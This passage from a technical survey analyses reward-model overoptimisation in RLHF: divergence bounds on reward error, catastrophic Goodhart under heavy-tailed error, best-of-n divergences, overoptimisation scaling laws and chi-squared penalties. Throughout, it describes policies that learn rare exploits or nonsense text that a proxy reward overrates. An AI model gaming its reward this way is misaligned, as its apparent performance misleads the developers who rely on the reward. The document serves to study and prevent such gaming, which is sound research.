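C_prompt is the root mean square of the ratio between how often a prompt occurs in use and how often it occurs in the labelled data. If coding prompts make up 10% of the labelled data but 50% of use, C_prompt is about 1.67. C_policy applies the same calculation to the responses to each prompt and takes the highest value across prompts. Labelling a more representative set of prompts reduces C_prompt, and labelling responses closer to those of the current policy reduces C_policy.

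The split bound can be much looser than the original because C_policy is set by the worst prompt. Suppose the policy has learned the one-in-a-million exploit on 1% of prompts and is unchanged on the rest, and that the prompt distribution has not shifted. The coverage coefficient is then 1.41, but C_policy is 10.05, the value for the affected prompts alone.

### The bounds for a rare exploit

In the running example, optimisation raises the probability of an exploit from 0.000001 to 0.01. Let the reward error be M on the exploit and zero on every other response. The average error after optimisation is then exactly 0.01M, and the bounds give these values:

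| Measure | What the developer must know about the error | Limit on average error |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | its range | 0.01M |
| KL, with Pinsker's inequality | its range | 0.20M |
| KL, with Donsker-Varadhan | its exponential moments | 0.01M |
| Chi-squared | its root mean square, 0.001M | 0.01005M |
| Maximum density ratio | its average size, 0.000001M | 0.01M |

The last row uses the simplest bound, which says that the average error is at most the largest density ratio times the average absolute error under the reference policy. Here the bound is 10,000 × 0.000001M = 0.01M.

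The two KL rows use the same divergence, 0.082, but one limit is twenty times the other. Pinsker's inequality holds for any distribution of errors within the range, including the worst case, where half the responses sit at each end. The standard deviation is 0.5M in that case, but the actual value is 0.001M. The Donsker-Varadhan limit uses the actual distribution, and it is tight here because the exploit policy is the reference policy reweighted by an exponential of the error.

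Measures that give more weight to large density ratios require less knowledge of extreme errors. A bound based on total variation requires the largest error, one based on chi-squared requires only the root mean square error, and one based on the maximum ratio requires only the average size of the error. However, a developer who switches to a more tail-sensitive measure will have a larger divergence in the bound.

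The chi-squared bound in the table is tight only because the example uses the true root mean squared error. A tester who estimates this error from 10,000 reference policy responses misses the exploit 99% of the time. The estimate is then zero, and so is the apparent limit on average error after optimisation. In the other 1% of cases, the tester almost always sees the exploit once, estimates the error at 0.01M instead of 0.001M, and gets a limit of 0.10M.

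A sample can miss rare errors. If 10,000 draws contain no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of an error is still about 0.0003. If no error exceeds M, the root mean squared error could be as high as 0.017M, which raises the chi-squared bound to 0.17M. That is close to the 0.20M from Pinsker's inequality, so most of the chi-squared bound's apparent advantage came from knowing the error in advance.

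*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for best-of-n. If responses at each score rank have the same average true reward under two reward models, except among the top-scoring fraction δ, then the true reward that best-of-n achieves with the two models differs by at most nδ times the range of true reward. A flaw in the top millionth of scores therefore has little effect until n approaches a million, and a set of test responses cannot show what will happen when n exceeds the size of the set.

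Best-of-10,000 on the example prompt would return the exploit only 1% of the time, so it is no more likely to find it than the tester was. A reinforcement learning run that samples a million responses from the reference policy has a 63% chance of finding the exploit at least once. If it does, the high score makes the exploit more likely in later samples, which doesn't happen with best-of-n.

### Heavy-tailed error and catastrophic Goodhart

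*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL limit places no limit on average error if the exponential moment requirement isn't met.

Their central theorem concerns any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. However large a target average and however small a KL budget one chooses, some other distribution reaches the target within the budget. The proof constructs it as follows:

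1. Choose a high threshold t and a constant c. Raise the total probability of all values above t to c/t, keeping their relative frequencies, and scale down everything else.
2. The average rises by roughly c or more, because a probability of c/t now sits on values greater than t.
3. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · log(1/F(t)), where F(t) is the original probability of exceeding t.
4. For a heavy-tailed distribution, log(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than any multiple of t. As t increases, the KL divergence therefore shrinks to zero while the gain stays at c or more.

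Since c can be any size, the gain has no limit. The result extends to language models, where the reward depends only on the finished text. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true reward is light-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, but no higher true reward.

The KL divergence of such a policy can be small. Suppose, for example, that the error exceeds t with probability t⁻³ under the reference policy, for every t above 1. Errors above 1,000,000 then have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Raising that probability to 0.001 adds at least 1,000 to the average error, and about 1,500 if the relative frequencies of errors above 1,000,000 stay the same. The KL divergence is only about 0.034 nats, less than half that of the policy with the rare exploit. Raising the probability of errors above 1,000,000,000 to 0.000001 also adds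 at least 1,000, with a KL divergence of about 0.00005 nats.

With an exponential tail, the same shift in probability would require a large KL divergence. If the error exceeded t with probability exp(−t), putting 0.001 of the probability beyond 1,000,000 would take about 1,000 nats.

Chi-squared does reflect the change in the heavy-tailed case, with a value of about 10¹². The Cauchy-Schwarz bound is valid because the error has a finite mean square of 3, but it only limits the average error to about 1.7 million, more than a thousand times the actual value. A small chi-squared rules out a large average error, which a small KL does not do here, but chi-squared does not give a good estimate of the error.

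*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives another example of KL failing, this time under occasional best-of-n selection. A selector chooses from n independent values whose tails fall as exp(−t^θ), with θ below 1. It picks the largest with probability c/log n and otherwise picks one at random. As n grows, the KL-based measure of how much the choice depends on the values stays bounded, but the average selected value grows without limit, at least as fast as (log n)^(1/θ − 1).

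Their replacement uses Rényi divergence of an order above 1. Applied to the error, it limits exploitability to

C · (2^(1/θ) · [D_α(π ‖ π₀) + k]^(1/θ) + 2)

where C is the scale of the error and k depends on α and θ. This covers tails of the form exp(−t^θ) for any positive θ, including heavy ones. It does not cover power laws such as t⁻³, which fall more slowly than any of them. The bound also stays above 2C when the two policies are identical and exploitability is zero, so it is informative only about large changes.

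Kwa and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for light-tailed error, where a bounded KL divergence implies a bounded average error. By the Donsker-Varadhan bound, this average approaches its value under the reference policy as the divergence approaches zero. They also prove that true reward under the KL-regularised optimum grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that true reward is unbounded and that true reward and error are independent and both light-tailed. The results are similar if the optimiser keeps only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a rising threshold. Under slightly stronger tail conditions, average true reward then returns to its starting value if the error is heavy-tailed and keeps rising if the error is light-tailed.

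The heavy-tail theorem shows that bad policies exist within a small KL budget, but it does not show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on the training dynamics, and that reward and KL divergence are more likely to grow together. A language model with a limited context length has a finite number of possible responses, so the largest reward error is finite and the error distribution cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. The theorem is still relevant in practice if the errors look heavy-tailed over the range an optimiser can reach.

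### How heavy the tails of real reward models are

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling model. They could not observe the reward error, so they examined the models' scores. They reasoned that light-tailed scores make heavy-tailed error unlikely. Heavy-tailed error could still produce light-tailed scores if it cancelled an equally heavy-tailed true reward, but they consider this unusual.

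The OpenAssistant and Starling reward models each scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts from the chat version of Llama 7B. OpenAssistant's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts both looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could suggest a heavy tail.

Random sampling reveals little about extreme responses, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best sequence had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average score. Best-of-n sampling reaches the same divergence at n ≈ 1.7 million. This exploit was therefore too improbable and too weakly rewarded to produce catastrophic Goodhart, but the search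 covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences.

Later evidence is similar for ordinary text but less reassuring for optimised text. Zhang and colleagues observe that widely used open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts, so for some experiments they had to make the rewards heavy-tailed artificially. They did this by raising the size of each score to a power of up to 10 and keeping its sign, which preserves every ranking. With these transformed scores and a KL penalty, the rating from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference.

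Best-of-n uses only the ranks of the scores, so it would choose the same responses before and after that transformation. The shape of the score distribution can therefore greatly affect KL-regularised training without affecting best-of-n.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy to attack an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. The reward model received the policy's response tokens without the prompt, and the policy could earn high scores with nonsensical text. Under a KL penalty, the scores developed a heavier right tail than a normal distribution, and a separate reward model's rating rose and then fell. Penalising Rényi divergence of order 2 or 4 reduced both effects.

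These scores came from trained policies, but the Donsker-Varadhan bound and the heavy-tail theorem concern tails under the reference policy. A tail heavier than that of a normal distribution may also be light enough for exponential moments to exist. The experiment therefore does not show that the Skywork model's errors were heavy-tailed before training. It does suggest that scores on ordinary text poorly predict the scores an attacker can reach.

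Some work on selecting responses uses "heavy tail" in a different sense. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) rescaled scores to lie between 0 and 1 and called a tail heavy when many responses scored close to the maximum. They estimated tails separately for 500 prompts, with 1,024 responses to each, and found a range from light to heavy. Because they define it this way, their results do not show whether extreme errors satisfy the conditions of Kwa and colleagues' theorems.

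### Why light tails are not enough

The theorem that light-tailed error leads to ever higher true reward assumes that error and true reward are independent. Real reward models probably violate this assumption. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their finding of light tails seems to conflict with the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues observed. They suspect this is because error and true reward are dependent, but they also mention that the reward models Gao and colleagues used may have had heavy-tailed errors.

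Gui and colleagues work out how tails and dependence affect best-of-n when true reward is bounded. If the error is independent of true reward, the outcome at very large n depends on its tail:

- With normally distributed error, true reward approaches its maximum.
- With Laplace error, which has exponential tails, it levels off above the reference average.
- With heavier tails, such as power laws, it returns to the reference average.

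Dependence between the error and the true reward can reverse the result for normal errors. If the error varies most on responses with low true reward, the highest scores eventually come from bad responses whose errors happen to be large and positive. Best-of-n then does worse than picking a response at random. In one simulation where this happened, the reward model still ranked up to 83% of pairs correctly.

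The same mechanism appears in Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. They treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest score among correct answers and the highest among incorrect ones. Suppose both sets of scores are normal and correct answers have the higher mean, but incorrect answers have the larger standard deviation. Accuracy improves at first and then falls towards zero. The highest incorrect score catches up at roughly

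n* = exp((difference in means)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²))

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1.0 for correct answers and 1.3 for incorrect ones, n* is about 260. Raising the standard deviation for incorrect answers to 1.5 lowers n* to about 7. Both cases have light tails and satisfy the Donsker-Varadhan bound, which limits how quickly the average error grows. The error can still grow faster than the proxy reward, and true reward then falls.

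Gui and colleagues also looked for such failures in existing data, covering 13 reward models on five tasks with 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, the top-scoring eighth of responses was correct less often than average, and all six involved writing code. They then tested which statistics predict where a cap on n would improve correctness on held-out data. They scored each statistic by AUC, the chance that it ranks a case where the cap helps above one where it does not.

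As a predictor of whether a cap would help, the spread of scores at the top of the distribution had an AUC of 0.355, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Two statistics that use correctness labels as well as scores did much better. One based on the correctness of the top-scoring responses reached 0.983, and ordinary ranking accuracy reached 0.972. Caps helped in only nine of 130 tests, so these results rest on few positive cases, but they don't support using score tails alone as a warning sign.

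### The reference policy is not the training data

The reward-shift bound uses the divergence between the optimised policy and D_train, but developers usually compute divergence from the reference policy. Tang and colleagues write π_ref for both the reference policy and the policy that supplied responses for labelling, though they note that the latter may be a mixture of earlier policies. When these two policies differ, the chi-squared divergence that developers can compute is not the one in the bound.

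The coverage coefficient relative to the reference policy can be much lower or much higher than the coefficient relative to the training data. In the exploit example, the coefficient relative to the reference policy is 10.05. If the labelled responses came from other models that write the exploit once in a billion attempts, the coefficient relative to the training data is about 316. If annotators had deliberately included the exploit in 0.1% of labelled responses, it would be 1.04. A developer who compares the optimised policy only with the reference policy would compute 10.05 regardless of the training data.

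Poor coverage can also exist before optimisation begins. Suppose half of the reference policy's answers use a format that appears in only 1% of the labelled responses. The policy's KL divergence from itself is zero, but its coverage coefficient relative to the training data is about 5. Limiting KL divergence would keep the optimised policy close to a distribution on which the reward model may already be unreliable.

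Developers often cannot compute the right density ratio because people or discontinued models wrote some of the labelled responses. Estimates of the ratio from samples are unreliable for rare exploits.

Hsu and colleagues avoid this problem by using a bound in which both factors refer to the reference policy. The bound applies the same square root to the chi-squared divergence, which can be computed, and multiplies the result by the root mean squared error on reference responses. That error is unknown, so the developer has to measure it on fresh responses from the reference policy.

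Measuring the error is difficult under either version. Tang and colleagues note that preference labels do not normally reveal it, because it depends on the true reward of each response. The labels also do not reveal a constant added to every score. If that constant is 5 and the scores are otherwise correct, the root mean squared error is 5 and the reward-shift bound cannot fall below 5, even though exploitability is zero.

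### Why an upper bound need not rank reward models

An upper bound is correct as long as the actual error stays below it, so a reward model with a higher bound can still be safer. The four-response table at the start of the report provides a case. One reward model overrates D, the rare false answer, and the other swaps the scores of B and C. For best-of-16, with both the error and the divergence measured against the reference policy, the chi-squared bound gives:

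| Reward model | Root mean squared error | Coverage coefficient | Limit on average error | Actual average error | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrates D | 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0.149 | 0.139 |
| Swaps B and C | 0.23 | 1.58 | 0.36 | below 0.001 | 0.033 |

The bound is nearly twice as high for the reward model that swaps B and C, although the other reward model is four times as exploitable. Swapping B and C creates errors on 59% of reference responses, which raises the root mean square error. But best-of-16 almost always finds A, which this reward model correctly scores highest, so these errors have little effect. D accounts for only 1% of reference responses, but optimisation raises its probability to 15%.

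Subtracting the average error before applying Cauchy-Schwarz gives a tighter limit on exploitability, but it does not correct the order. The limits become 0.17 for the reward model that overrates D and 0.28 for the one that swaps B and C. Rewriting the earlier covariance formula for a single prompt shows what is missing:

X(π) = (correlation of e and w under π₀) · (standard deviation of e under π₀) · √χ²(π ‖ π₀)

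The Cauchy-Schwarz bound replaces the correlation with 1, its largest possible value. In the rare-exploit example the correlation is 1, which is why chi-squared did so well there. In the table, the correlation is 0.80 for the reward model that overrates D and 0.12 for the one that swaps B and C.

For best-of-n with continuous scores, the divergences depend only on n, so the bound at a given n ranks reward models only by the size of their errors on the reference policy's responses. Estimating the correlation would show whether optimisation favours the responses with those errors. However, this requires true rewards for the responses whose probability rises most, and a sample from the reference policy may contain none of them.

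## KL divergence as a measure of optimisation pressure

Experiments on overoptimisation usually plot true reward against the KL divergence between the optimised and reference policies. KL serves as a measure of optimisation pressure, or how hard an optimiser has pushed up the proxy reward. Researchers already used it this way before Gao and colleagues found simple formulas for how true reward rises and then falls as KL grows. The formulas fit well, but their coefficients depend on the reward model, and KL gives no information about them.

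### The experiment

The researchers started from GPT-3 language models that they had fine-tuned on human demonstrations. Most experiments used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters. They optimised against each proxy reward model using best-of-n, with n up to 60,000, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that updates the policy in many small steps. They set the KL penalty in PPO to zero in all but one group of runs. They took the gold model's scores as true reward.

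One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Using a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-n sampling selected the correct answer, "A sponge", at n = 10, with a gold score of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000 it selected a sentence about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it selected a sentence about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than that of the correct answer. Scores on single prompts fluctuate like this, and the curve becomes smooth only when averaged over many prompts.

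### The fitted curves

Write d for the square root of KL(π ‖ π₀), and R for the gain in average gold score over the initial policy. The fitted formulas are

Best-of-n: R = d · (α − β · d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · log d)

Each method has its own α and β. Because d is the square root of KL, the best-of-n formula equals α√KL − β · KL. The gain peaks at α²/(4β), when d = α/(2β). A caption in the paper's appendix mistakenly gives α/(2β), the distance at the peak, as the maximum gold score.

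With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, best-of-n peaks at a KL of 4 nats (n ≈ 147) and loses its whole gain at 16 nats (n ≈ 24 million). The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls more slowly, losing its whole gain at about 7.4 times the KL of its peak, compared with 4 times for best-of-n. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so the formula cannot be right for very small KL. The researchers tried a similar formula with a finite slope, but it extrapolated substantially worse.

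The best-of-n formula, chosen using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), accurately predicted the gold scores in data collected later, up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

However, these curves describe only true reward, and exploitability also depends on the proxy reward. Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores. The scores seemed to grow roughly in proportion to d at high KL, but a straight line fitted them poorly.

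### What the coefficients mean

If the proxy gain is roughly a · d, the exploitability of best-of-n is roughly

X ≈ (a − α) · d + β · d²

Gao and colleagues explain the two terms with Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They attribute a − α to regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for a high score also selects for random error. If true reward and error are independent and normal with equal variances, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of true reward. True reward still rises under this kind of error, so the error cannot explain the later fall.

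"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes most of β, the coefficient of the term that lowers true reward as KL divergence grows, to extremal Goodhart. This happens when optimisation reaches responses unlike the training data and the proxy stops tracking true reward. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better because this was true of every length in its data, and then overrate answers far longer than those. The experiments did not isolate this effect, so the attribution is an interpretation.

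The coefficients changed smoothly with reward model size, roughly in line with the logarithm of parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every size, while β fell as the reward model grew. These trends made it possible to predict the peak gold score for other sizes.

The amount of training data had a less regular effect. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. More data than that raised gold scores and reduced overoptimisation, but the coefficients followed no clean trend. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons did not help, while training on 8,000 different comparisons gave a substantially better result.

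KL tracked exploitability when the researchers changed only the policy's size. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher gold score. But both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also similar. For a fixed reward model and optimiser, KL can therefore indicate how far exploitation has gone. A developer with a new reward model would first have to estimate its α and β, which requires true rewards for optimised responses.

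### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

Gold score rose and later fell under both methods, but both changes took far more KL with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n. Best-of-n searches close to the reference policy, and its KL grows roughly as log n. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the last, and without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly as the square of the number of steps. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score. Reinforcement learning initially had a larger gap between the two scores but reached a higher peak gold score.

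The researchers therefore warn against using KL to compare how much optimisation different algorithms have done. They point out that a policy can change in ways that increase KL without affecting either reward, while a very small but well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially and add little KL.

They also varied the KL penalty, using a policy and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score depended only on the KL the policy had reached. A stronger penalty made training settle at a lower KL, which had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

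At the same KL, policies trained with a KL penalty had higher proxy scores but not measurably higher gold scores, so their exploitability was greater. Even with one reward model and one algorithm, KL predicted the gold score but did not determine the gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be particularly sensitive to training settings. PPO also has a built-in penalty on moving away from a recent version of the policy, and they could not explain why this seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit KL penalty.

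*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the related criticism that KL penalties and early stopping limit the available gain without separating earned reward from exploited reward.

### Deriving the divergences of best-of-n

For best-of-n, the KL on the horizontal axis comes from a formula in n, and so do the other divergences. Take one prompt, and let u be the quantile of a response's proxy reward, meaning the share of reference responses that score no higher. If scores are continuous and no two responses tie, u is uniform between 0 and 1 under the reference policy. Best-of-n returns a response with a quantile of at most u only if all n draws have quantiles of at most u, which happens with probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density

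w(u) = n · uⁿ⁻¹

The density under the reference policy is 1, so w(u) is also the density ratio. Three divergences follow:

- KL is the average of log w under best-of-n, which is log n + (n − 1) · (average of log u). The average of log u is −1/n, so KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.
- Chi-squared is the average of w² under the reference policy, minus 1. That is n²/(2n − 1) − 1, which simplifies to (n − 1)²/(2n − 1).
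- The maximum ratio occurs at u = 1 and equals n.

Best-of-512 sampling has a KL divergence of 5.24 nats from the reference policy, a chi-squared divergence of about 255 and a maximum probability ratio of 512. It makes only the top-scoring 1.2% of reference responses more likely, and these make up 99.8% of the responses it returns.

Every f-divergence and Rényi divergence is calculated from w. Since w contains only n and u, and u is always uniform under the reference policy, these divergences depend only on n. Best-of-n's win rate against the reference policy, as judged by the proxy, also depends only on n. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that this win rate is at most n/(n + 1), and equals that value when there are no ties. With n = 512 and no ties, it is 99.8%, however poor the reward model.

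### Equal divergence, different exploitability

The reward model affects the outcome through the errors at each quantile. If ē(u) is the average reward error of responses at quantile u, then

X = ∫₀¹ (n · uⁿ⁻¹ − 1) · ē(u) du

The factor in brackets is the same for every reward model. A divergence depends on that factor but not on ē(u), so at equal n it has the same value for a sound reward model and an exploitable one. The table compares three reward models at n = 512. The bound is the chi-squared limit on average error from the previous section, with both factors measured against the reference policy.

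| Reward errors | KL | Chi-squared | Maximum ratio | Chi-squared bound | Actual average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.24 | 255 | 512 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 on the highest-scoring 0.2% of responses | 5.24 | 255 | 512 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| 1 on the lowest-scoring 0.2% of responses | 5.24 | 255 | 512 | 0.72 | 0.00 |

The two flawed reward models make errors of the same size equally often, so the bound is the same for both. But best-of-512 often selects from the top 0.2% and almost never from the bottom 0.2%.

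*APLOT* (2025), which proposes a way to train reward models, compares the gold scores of several reward models at best-of-n KL values from 0 to 5 nats. The KL axis is n on a different scale, so it shows how much search took place, and any separation between the curves has to come from the reward models. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) tests a strong and a weak reward model over the same values of n, and performance falls at large n with the weak one.

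Aminian and colleagues also study soft best-of-n, which picks one of the n draws at random, with higher-scoring draws more likely. Their upper bound on its KL divergence depends on n, on how strongly the selection favours high scores, and on the largest possible reward, but not on the reward error.

### When responses repeat

The formulas for best-of-n assume no ties, which is wrong when the same response can be drawn more than once. Many papers treated log n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL until Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, which has two equally likely responses with different rewards, the true KL never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69), but the formula grows without limit as n increases.

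They also prove that the formula is nearly exact when repeats are unlikely. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 1,000 and δ = 10⁻⁹, the error is at most 0.002 nats. Long responses often have probabilities this low, but one-word answers do not.

When repeats are common, the true KL depends on the reward model. For the four-response example at the start of the report, the formula gives 3.62 nats at n = 100, but the true KL is 2.60 for the reward model that overrates the rare false answer D and 0.92 for the one that swaps B and C. The more exploitable reward model has the higher KL here because the response it scores highest is rare. The KL would still be 2.60 if D were an excellent answer and its high score were accurate.

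### What the argument does not rule out

The argument covers divergences between best-of-n and the reference policy. A divergence from the reward model's training data can differ between reward models at equal n. For a response y with quantile u, the density ratio is then

n · uⁿ⁻¹ · π₀(y) / D_train(y)

The last two terms depend on the response, so the divergence changes with which responses the reward model ranks highly. It would be large if those responses were missing from the reward model's training data. But if all the labelled responses came from the reference policy, the extra factor is 1 and the divergence again depends only on n.

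The argument also does not apply to measures that use the reward model's internal features, or any other distance between responses, because they depend on what the selected responses are like.

Policies trained by reinforcement learning are another exception, because training responds to the sizes of the scores, not only their order. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives the KL of the exact KL-regularised optimum for a finite set of responses. This KL depends on the reference probabilities, the proxy rewards and the penalty strength. Two reward models can therefore produce different KL values at the same penalty, but the expression does not include true reward.

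An example from the same paper shows that KL can be the same whether or not the policy exploits an error in the reward model. Response 1 has a true reward of 1, and responses 2 and 3 have a true reward of 0. The training data compares responses 1 and 2 a thousand times but compares 1 and 3 only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that single comparison wrongly favours response 3 with probability 0.27, in which case the fitted reward model puts response 3 infinitely far above response 1. If the reference policy gives all three responses equal probability, then as the penalty weakens, the policy settles on response 1 if the label was right and on response 3 if it was wrong. Its KL is log 3, about 1.10, in both cases, but its true reward is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

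### Later tests and revisions

Later work has found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied it to methods that train a policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. With win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold scores, the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL. *RePO* (2025) fitted the same formula without KL, defining d as the average margin by which the policy favours winning responses over losing ones. A good fit to the formula is therefore weak evidence that KL itself drives overoptimisation.

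A more direct test of what determines the curve comes from Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*. They consider the exact KL-regularised optimum and prove that, for small KL, the gain in true reward is approximately

A · √KL + B · KL

This has the same form as the best-of-n curve, with B in place of −β, but here the coefficients have explicit formulas. A is √2 times the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy, times the standard deviation of true reward. B depends on whether responses with unusually high or low proxy scores are better than average, with a correction for skewed scores. The same KL can therefore produce different gains in true reward, depending on A and B.

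The theorem also applies if reward error takes the place of true reward. To first order, exploitability at small KL is then

X ≈ √2 · (correlation of error and proxy reward) · (standard deviation of error) · √KL

If two reward models both have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, but the correlation is 0.8 for one and 0.1 for the other, their exploitability at 0.1 nats is about 0.18 and 0.02, respectively.

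Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from human ratings of 30% of their summaries, translations and stories, then predicted the gains on the rest. Predictions using both A and B had lower error than those using A alone or assuming no gain. But they tested KL only up to 0.1 nats, less than the 0.19 nats of best-of-2. When they trained a language model on preferences instead of reweighting a fixed set of items, the gain was about half that of the idealised optimum at the same KL.

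Aouad and colleagues study much stronger optimisation and add the amount of preference data to the curve. In their theoretical model, rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they prove that

gain in true reward ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the chance that a given response is a candidate answer to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the bound stops rising, so a larger KL budget is worth having only with more data. A hundredfold increase in comparisons raises the useful budget by about 4.6 nats.

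Their experiments varied M from 600 to 300,000 and searched up to n = 8,192, a KL divergence of about 8 nats. For the smallest proxy, √log M fit the peak gold score with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for √M. A fit to log M was almost as good, at 0.990, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. They also tested an approximation to the KL-regularised optimum but left policy training to future work. Their law gives an upper limit on the true reward that a given amount of data can support, but doesn't predict how much error an optimiser will find in a particular reward model.

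Changing the reward model during training can change the true reward reached at a given KL. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the effect of collecting new labels and retraining the reward model k times during training. If α and β stay the same each time and the distances add up, the gold score at a given total distance d rises by β · d · log k. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports a similar improvement in a summarisation experiment, using a method that retrains the reward model as the policy changes. The method matched ordinary PPO until the first retraining, after 100,000 samples, and then improved significantly while PPO stagnated.

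A high KL does not necessarily mean that true reward has started to fall. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compared its training method with KL penalties of several strengths and found that its method avoided overoptimisation at larger KL distances.

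## Replacing KL with chi-squared

The KL penalty grows with the logarithm of the density ratio, so a policy receives only a small penalty for making a very rare response common. Chi-squared divergence grows with the ratio itself. It also appears in the Cauchy-Schwarz bound on reward error, which is a theoretical reason to use it as the penalty instead.

### Two optimal policies and one outlier

With an f-divergence penalty of strength β, the optimal policy satisfies one condition for every response it can produce:

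r̂(y) = β · f′(w) + constant

Here f′, the derivative of f, is the marginal cost of raising the response's probability. It grows like log w for KL and like w for chi-squared. If the penalty uses half the chi-squared divergence, as two of the papers below do, the solutions are

KL: w = exp(r̂/β) / Z

Chi-squared: w = (r̂ − λ) / β, or 0 where that is negative

The constants Z and λ make the probabilities sum to one. If the highest and lowest proxy rewards differ by 1 and β is 0.05, the KL optimum can make a response up to 485 million times as likely as it is under the reference policy, while the chi-squared optimum can make it at most 21 times as likely.

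Consider a prompt with three possible responses. The reference policy gives a good answer half the time, with a true and proxy reward of 0.5. Almost all its other answers are weak, with a true and proxy reward of 0. Once in a million attempts it writes an exploit, which has a true reward of 0 and a proxy reward of 1. The optimal policies give these probabilities:

| β | KL: good answer | KL: exploit | Chi-squared: good answer | Chi-squared: exploit |
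|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.3% | 0.03% | over 99.99% | 0.0007% |
| 0.05 | 95.8% | 4.2% | over 99.99% | 0.0012% |
| 0.03 | 2.8% | 97.2% | over 99.99% | 0.0019% |
| 0.01 | about 0% | about 100% | over 99.99% | 0.0052% |

A well-tuned KL penalty does almost as well here, since β = 0.08 gives the good answer a probability of 99.7%. But chi-squared is safe over a much wider range of β. With chi-squared, the exploit reaches a probability of one half only when β falls to about one millionth.

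This protection also limits how often the policy gives rare but excellent answers. If the rare response deserved its high score, the chi-squared optimum at β = 0.01 would still produce it only about once in 19,000 attempts.

### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It rearranges the KL optimum so that the reward equals β log w plus a constant, then puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, change one line of this method. Their version, chi-squared preference optimisation, minimises

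−log σ(β · [φ(w⁺) − φ(w⁻)]), where φ(w) = w + log w

The ratios w⁺ and w⁻ are for the chosen and rejected responses. In DPO, the link function φ is log w. The extra w comes from adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. Chi-squared alone would not work because its optimum gives some responses zero probability, and one cannot tell from a zero probability how low the reward was. The KL term keeps every probability positive, even with a small weight. The method also clips the difference inside the loss to limit the effect of extreme ratios.

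The main theorem compares the trained policy with any other policy π*. With a suitable β, the true reward of the trained policy falls short of that of π* by at most a constant times

V · e^(2R) · √(C(π*) · log(N/δ) / n)

where n is the number of comparisons, R is the largest possible true reward, V limits the reward differences that the policies imply, N is the number of candidate policies and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. C(π*) is the coverage coefficient of π*, the average density ratio over its own responses.

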